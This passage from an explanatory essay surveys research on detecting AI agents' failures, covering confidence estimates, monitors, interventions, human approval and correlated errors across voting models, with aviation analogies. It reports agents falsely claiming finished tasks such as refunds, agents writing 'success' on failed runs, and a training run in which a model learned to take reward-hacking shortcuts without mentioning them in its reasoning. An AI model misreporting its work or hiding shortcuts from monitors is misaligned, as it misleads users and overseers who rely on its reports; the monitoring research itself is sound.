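In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. Another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before each attempt, at three points during it and after it. This copy could read the files but not run the tests. The table gives the AUROC of these estimates, where guessing would score 0.5.

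| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC three-quarters through | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

None of these scores is good enough for a trigger, and with only 100 tasks, the differences between columns could be due to chance. Seeing the finished work did not clearly help. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the model more confident and keeps it from taking the task's difficulty into account.

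Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the task to 17% at three-quarters. But it fell by 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed, so a trigger based on falling confidence would have stopped successful runs at least as readily as failed ones.

Comparing models would not have solved the problem either. Before the attempts, all three made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. They agreed mainly because they were all too optimistic.

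Asking the copy to look for bugs, rather than to check that the solution was correct, reduced the share of failed solutions it rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. For GPT, however, this lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so simply rescaling the estimates would have worked as well. For the other two models, it lowered the estimates more for bad solutions, but that difference could be due to chance.

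The way confidence changes varies between tests. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that Claude models became more overconfident as they worked through a different set of programming tasks, while most OpenAI models became modestly better at predicting success. A designer would have to measure these changes separately for each model and type of task.

Such measurements can also make a detector look better than it is. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small model attempted household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld. Its confidence had an AUROC of about 0.79 when the researchers pooled all the steps, but only 0.56 at the first step. If failed runs last longer, most late steps come from failures, and a score that falls with every step will appear to predict them. The first-step figure avoids this problem, so it is a fairer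 test of whether the model can predict failure.

### Unfinished work reported as done

An agent may also report success when it has failed. For example, it might tell an airline customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of one. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls this false success and looks for it in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by models from late 2025 and early 2026. A program checked the final state of the simulated system to determine whether each run had succeeded.

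| Type of service | Runs | Failures | Reported as done | Admitted or handed over | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Assuming every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about one claim in nine was false for the airline and retail agents, compared with one in 240 for telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check independently whether the fix had worked. That probably explains much of the difference, although Advani notes that establishing the cause would take more settings of this kind.

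A common safeguard is to have a second language model read the transcript of the run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five judges with five different prompts, and none had an AUROC above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. A confident closing message tended to lead the judges to rate the work as done.

A much simpler classifier, based on how often words and pairs of words appeared, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. For the same number of flagged runs, it caught four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. Advani labelled the failures by the wording of the closing message, so the classifier might merely have learned the labelling rule, but it did almost as well without that message. It also scored 0.95 on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving apps such as email and shopping, where the labels came from a status field that the agent filled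 in.

That status field was a poor signal of failure. Two of the four agent designs in AppWorld always wrote "success" when they finished. The other two sometimes reported failure, but still wrote "success" in 76% of the failed runs where they gave a status. The faulty air data unit on the Qantas flight also marked bad output as valid.

### How early an alarm can come

A check on the final message comes too late to prevent harm during the task. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (*When Evidence is Sparse*, 2026) had three language models reread failed runs and rate each step's relevance to the failure. The models rated only 11% of steps in AppWorld as highly relevant. On average, the first highly relevant step came 63% of the way through a run in AppWorld and 69% of the way through in ALFWorld. The models knew how each run had ended and may still have missed subtler signs, but these figures suggest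 that a monitor watching a 100-step run would often have no strong evidence until after step 60.

Baidya and colleagues built a monitor that combines two signals. The first estimates the risk of failure from the whole run so far. The second is based on the few most suspicious steps, and rises later than the first but is more accurate. With a simple threshold, the combination predicted the outcome correctly in at most 77% of AppWorld runs and 95% of ALFWorld runs, about two percentage points better than the first signal alone. Operators can choose to get alarms earlier, but those alarms are less accurate. The monitor is cheap enough to run at every step, costing less than a thousandth as much per decision as querying GPT-5.2.

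Accuracy alone does not show how often a monitor raises false alarms, which depends partly on how it treats errors that the agent would have repaired. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that use websites, trained to recognise when a run has passed the first critical error that the agent never corrects and to treat earlier steps as healthy. This is a sensible target, but during a run nobody knows whether the agent will correct its latest error. Waiting to find out works like the persistence time in a flight computer, and the agent may do something irreversible in the meantime.

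### When an intervention makes things worse

An accurate, early alarm can still do harm if the response to it is poor. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small second model to predict whether an agent would fail, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. When the predicted risk of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

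One agent, MiniMax-M2.1, correctly answered 64% of questions on a test that required combining several facts, but at most 38.5% with interventions. On a test of general assistance, interventions lowered its success rate from 47% to at most 17%. The largest gain for any agent was 2.8 percentage points, for a small model that had completed 5.8% of ALFWorld tasks.

Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

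*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*,

so intervention helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, *p* was 89%, *r* about 12% and *d* about 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula gives a gain of 4.5 points, close to the 4.7 the researchers observed. With the same *r* and *d*, an agent that failed only 30% of its tasks would lose 36 points.

Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction would have gained only 4 to 8 points. The main weakness was the fallback, because after each alarm control stayed with the same agent, which also had to handle the interruption. This resembles reverting to a flight computer with the same fault. A competent person who took over might rescue far more runs, and could let a good run continue after a brief look. The results are therefore strong evidence against interrupting an agent and leaving it in control,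 but weaker evidence against handing control to someone else.

### Handing over to a person

In Advani's customer-service runs, agents sometimes escalated by transferring the customer to a human or asking whether to proceed. Escalations and plain admissions of failure made up 44% of all failures. Some escalations may have been false alarms, because an agent that transferred a customer it could have helped would normally fail the task.

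Many commercial coding and browser agents pause for approval before certain kinds of action, such as running a command or making a purchase. This trigger depends on what the agent is about to do, so it works even when the agent is confidently wrong, and the pause comes before the action can do harm. But if nearly every request is harmless, people will start approving them without reading them, just as they dismiss alarms that are usually false.

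A selective check could reduce the number of approval requests. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* describes an earlier system, InferAct, that looks for actions that may not match the user's intention before the agent carries them out. Developers can also have the agent work on a copy of the files or database. The original then remains a safe state to return to, like the delivery drone's recovery region, and a late alarm wastes only time. Working on a copy does not help when the agent sends an email or makes a payment, so approval is most valuable for such actions.

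### A signal that lost its value in training

Many agents write their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of failure. For example, a coding agent might write that it will change a test so that faulty code passes. Developers call such shortcuts reward hacking, because the agent gets credit without doing the intended work.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), this was a small run and not part of any production model. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions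 became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning could become. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it mentioned about 89 and didn't mention 11. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, the model took 126 at the end, mentioning 80 and not mentioning 46. Someone who counted only the mentions would have seen a fall of about 10%, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

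A signal can therefore lose its value once developers use it in training. Dragan and Popa give this as a reason Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same risk applies to other triggers. If developers rewarded an agent for avoiding alarms from Advani's classifier, it could learn to word its closing messages differently without finishing more of the work. Choosing the version of a model that sets off the fewest alarms would create similar but weaker pressure, even if nobody used the alarms in training.

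## Why lost competence is harder to detect than a hardware fault

When one of an Airbus's flight computers breaks, a second computer usually still works and can expose the fault. Running a second copy of a neural network doesn't expose a misread scan in this way, because both copies make the same mistake.

| | Broken sensor or computer | Learned system outside its competence |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a correct value to compare with? | Usually, from another sensor or channel | Seldom at the moment of decision |
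| Do redundant channels fail independently? | Mostly, unless they share a cause | Copies never do, and different models only partly |
| Does the failure change anything measurable? | Usually, because readings diverge or a part stops | Sometimes |
| Can engineers estimate its rate? | Yes, from service records | For common errors in known conditions |
| Is the fallback ready? | Yes, a spare computer is already running | Often it is a person who needs time |

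Hardware faults are not always easier to detect than lost competence. The sensors that froze before the Perpignan crash failed together and gave the same false value. Tape over a drone's lens changed the picture so much that a simple threshold could have detected it.

The correct answer needed to check a learned system's output often arrives only after the system has had to act. For example, an AI has to classify a woman's scan before a biopsy or the next screening, which may settle whether she has cancer. In contrast, a suspect airspeed reading on an aircraft can be checked immediately, because the other probes measure airspeed at the same moment.

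Engineers can estimate a learned system's error rate from labelled data. The runway detector was wrong on a fifth of its test images, so 500 labelled images would be enough to estimate its error rate to within about four percentage points. But the estimate may become wrong when conditions change. Suppose a detector errs on 0.1% of clear images and 5% of foggy ones. Its overall error rate rises from 0.15% when 1% of images are foggy to 1.1% when 20% are, although it performs exactly as before in each kind of weather. Hodge and colleagues call this a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct answers does not.

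Very rare failures are hard to measure in any software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish that software is reliable enough for life-critical uses. They also argue that when failures are this rare, experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently.

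A ready fallback, such as a spare computer, also makes detection easier, because the monitor can afford more false alarms.

### Copies agree when they are wrong

Suppose two computers run identical copies of a network on the same 1,000 scans. The network gets 50 scans wrong, and a failing memory chip in one computer corrupts the answers to two others. The copies disagree on those two scans and on none of the 50. Comparing their answers therefore detects the hardware fault but not the errors that both copies make.

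In aviation, the closer counterpart to lost competence is a design error in a specification that both channels share, such as the flawed algorithm on Qantas Flight 72.

Design errors are an imperfect analogy for a learned system's errors. Engineers expect to remove a design error once they find it, as Airbus did after the Qantas accident, whereas a learned system makes errors routinely, and retraining it to correct some may introduce others. But in both cases, adding another channel helps only if the new channel fails on different inputs.

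### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority result. The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Researchers asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

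The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson concluded that these mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical methods, not from ambiguities in the specification.

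The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing the work. The original paper warned that voting may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, but it did not reject voting.

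### Why hard inputs defeat several versions at once

Programmers can make the same mistakes without ever communicating. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this with a function *θ*(*x*), the share of all programs that people might write for a task that would fail on input *x*. If we choose two programs at random, both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

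P(both fail) = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

Independence would give only the first term, so the formula matches independence only when the variance is zero, that is, when every input is equally hard.

Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, 10% of programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the others. An average program then fails on one input in 10,000. Two programs picked at random both fail on one input in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as often as the one in 100 million expected if their failures were independent.

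Eckhardt and Lee analyzed a hypothetical set of programs that each failed on about two inputs in 10,000. A designer who assumed they failed independently would choose five versions to bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ by voting, but the model required 17. On the hardest inputs, voting can make failure more likely. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three fails 65% of the time, and a vote among five fails 68% of the time.

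The same reasoning applies to learned models, because a blurred sign or a tumour hidden by dense tissue is hard for most of them. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a related model to votes from 28 language models. In this fitted model, when errors are positively correlated, some error remains however large the committee becomes.

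### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

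One possible reason is that developers find unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that compilers and tests may have removed the unique faults from their programs and left the shared ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies the resulting tradeoff, in which testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

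Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right on 91–93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation *ρ* of 0.56, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

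*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4.

This correlation greatly weakens a trigger based on disagreement. Suppose two models each err on 8% of such choices, and the system calls a person whenever they disagree.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| First model's errors caught | 92% | 40% |
| Its correct answers flagged | 8% | 3.5% |
| Error rate when the models agree | 0.8% | 5.1% |

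If the models' errors were independent, agreement between them would cut the error rate by about nine-tenths. With the measured correlation, it cuts the rate by little more than a third. Choosing models from different companies may not help much, because Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models were about as correlated between companies as among Google's own models.

### What voting still gains

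Voting can be worthwhile even when errors are far from independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI agents. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. On a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, whereas 115 such failures would be expected if their errors were independent.

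Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed errors that only one program in a group made, but not those that two members shared. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

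*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell to 24% when all five came from the same model. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary inputs. A monitor based on disagreement between programs would therefore be weakest on the inputs where it is most likely to be needed.

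Voting works best when wrong answers differ from one another. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), one model produced 12 solutions to each of 30 problems from a mathematics competition. The model's most common answer was correct on 11 problems. The answer favoured by a panel of different models was correct on 17, the most possible with those solutions. There are many ways to get a competition problem wrong, so models seldom arrive at the same wrong answer.

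Multiple-choice questions leave fewer ways to be wrong. Liu found that every model on the panel gave the same wrong answer to 3% of a set of graduate-level science questions and 14% of a broader set. Comparing the models' answers could not have detected those errors. Asking one model repeatedly can be even less reliable. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) drew 50 answers to each science question from GPT-4.1, an older model. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

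A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on about 98% of questions.

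Voting added little to the accuracy of the three leading models in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Their majority was right on 93.3% of the pairs, compared with 92% for the average model. On a second set, about safety, the majority was right on only 68%, compared with 71% for the average model. Adding three of Google's Gemini models and five weaker open models raised the majority's accuracy on the second set to 71.3% but lowered it on the first to 91.5%. A designer would have to test each combination on labelled examples, since neither the models' accuracy nor their diversity is enough to predict how well voting will work.

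### Outputs that need no second opinion

Sometimes a system can check an answer directly, so it does not matter whether two models would make the same mistake. Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, checks every step of a proof by fixed rules. If a language model invents a step, Lean rejects the proof, however plausible the step looks. A rejected proof also makes a good trigger, because the model can try again.

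Proof checking in Lean is the strongest reply to the claim that lost competence is hard to detect, and that reply holds wherever people can specify precisely what counts as correct. But Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it receives, so if someone has translated the original problem wrongly, Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A person has to find this specification error by reading the statement.

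Tests on code are weaker because they cover only some inputs. All 48 programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues had passed 200 random tests, yet 21 failed at least once in the next million tests. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Tests are useful for rejecting programs that fail often but much less useful for showing that failures are rare.

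Checks on an agent's actions fall between these cases. A system can compare an agent's claim that it has issued a refund with the payment record to determine whether the money moved. It can check whether the customer was entitled to the refund only if the company's policy is precise enough for a program to apply.

### Scores and recorded data

Learned systems also offer some evidence that hardware does not. An Airbus sensor unit marks each reading only as valid or invalid, whereas a classifier can give every answer a graded score, and designers can adjust the threshold to suit the fallback. Even maximum softmax scores ranked most ImageNet errors below correct answers. A threshold works while conditions resemble those in which the designers set it. It failed at the Scottish screening service when a scanner update shifted the scores, and it fails for any mistake the model makes confidently.

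Recorded data help developers find errors after the event. When maintenance staff tested the Qantas fleet's faulty air data unit in 2006, they found nothing wrong, because an intermittent fault may not recur on the test bench. By contrast, a network with fixed settings gives the same answer each time it receives the same scan, so developers can reproduce an error, try a correction and test the new version on thousands of past cases before releasing it.

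Replaying recorded data works well for a system that only produces an assessment, such as a program that reads mammograms, but is less reliable for one that acts. If new software makes a driverless car turn earlier than the old version did, the recording no longer shows what the car's cameras would have captured next, so developers need a simulator. A recording also cannot include a kind of road closure that no car has yet encountered.

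### Physical measurements

A physical measurement can check a model's output without sharing the model's weaknesses. For example, an aircraft's position can be estimated from where the runway appears in a camera image. Even a rough satellite fix could reveal a large error in that estimate, though not a small one. At Perpignan, the weight calculated from fuel consumption exposed the frozen sensors because it did not depend on them.

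In *Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor*, Hübener, Luckner and Weber tested this approach on design errors in a conventional flight control system. They built 24 checks, most of which test whether the aircraft's movements or the computer's commands are physically plausible. One sounds an alarm if the pilot pushes the stick more than halfway to one side but the aircraft rolls at less than 3.4 degrees per second. The checks have their own requirements, so they don't necessarily repeat an error in the control law.

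The researchers simulated 26 dangerous failures in a regional jet. Together, the checks detected 17 of them in every test. They detected false activation of the stall protection, as on the Qantas flight, in 75% of tests. Their lowest detection rate was 37.5%, for false activation of the protection that limits how far the nose can pitch.

Greater sensitivity again came with false alarms. The check that was best at detecting the false stall protection was also one of two that gave false alarms in normal flight. In severe gusts, which an aircraft meets about once in 70,000 flight hours, individual checks gave false alarms in up to 22% of tests. Hübener and colleagues suggest adding a separate function to recognise severe gusts, or a warning that lets the pilot decide whether to switch.

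These checks also depend on the aircraft having a simpler control law to fall back on, one that engineers could prove free of errors. If it does, the same checks could monitor a learned controller, because the aircraft has to respond to the controller's commands in a physically plausible way. They help much less with a mammogram or a date of birth, because a wrong answer about either changes nothing that another instrument is measuring at the time.
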